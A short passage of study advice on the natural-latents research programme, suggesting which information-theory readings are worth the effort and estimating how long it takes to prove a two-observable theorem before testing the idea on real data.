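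Doubts about the programme matter more for the later stages of study than for the first. Chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas is useful throughout machine learning and statistics, so it is worth studying even if natural-latent research fails. f-divergences and Le Cam's theory also have many other uses, but few people need them. Even a contributor who spent many tokens on improving Lorell's theorem doubted that it was particularly important for the wider programme. An undecided reader could stop after proving the two-observable theorem, which takes about 12 hours for a mathematician or statistician and about 50 for a programmer, and look for a natural latent in a real dataset before reading further.
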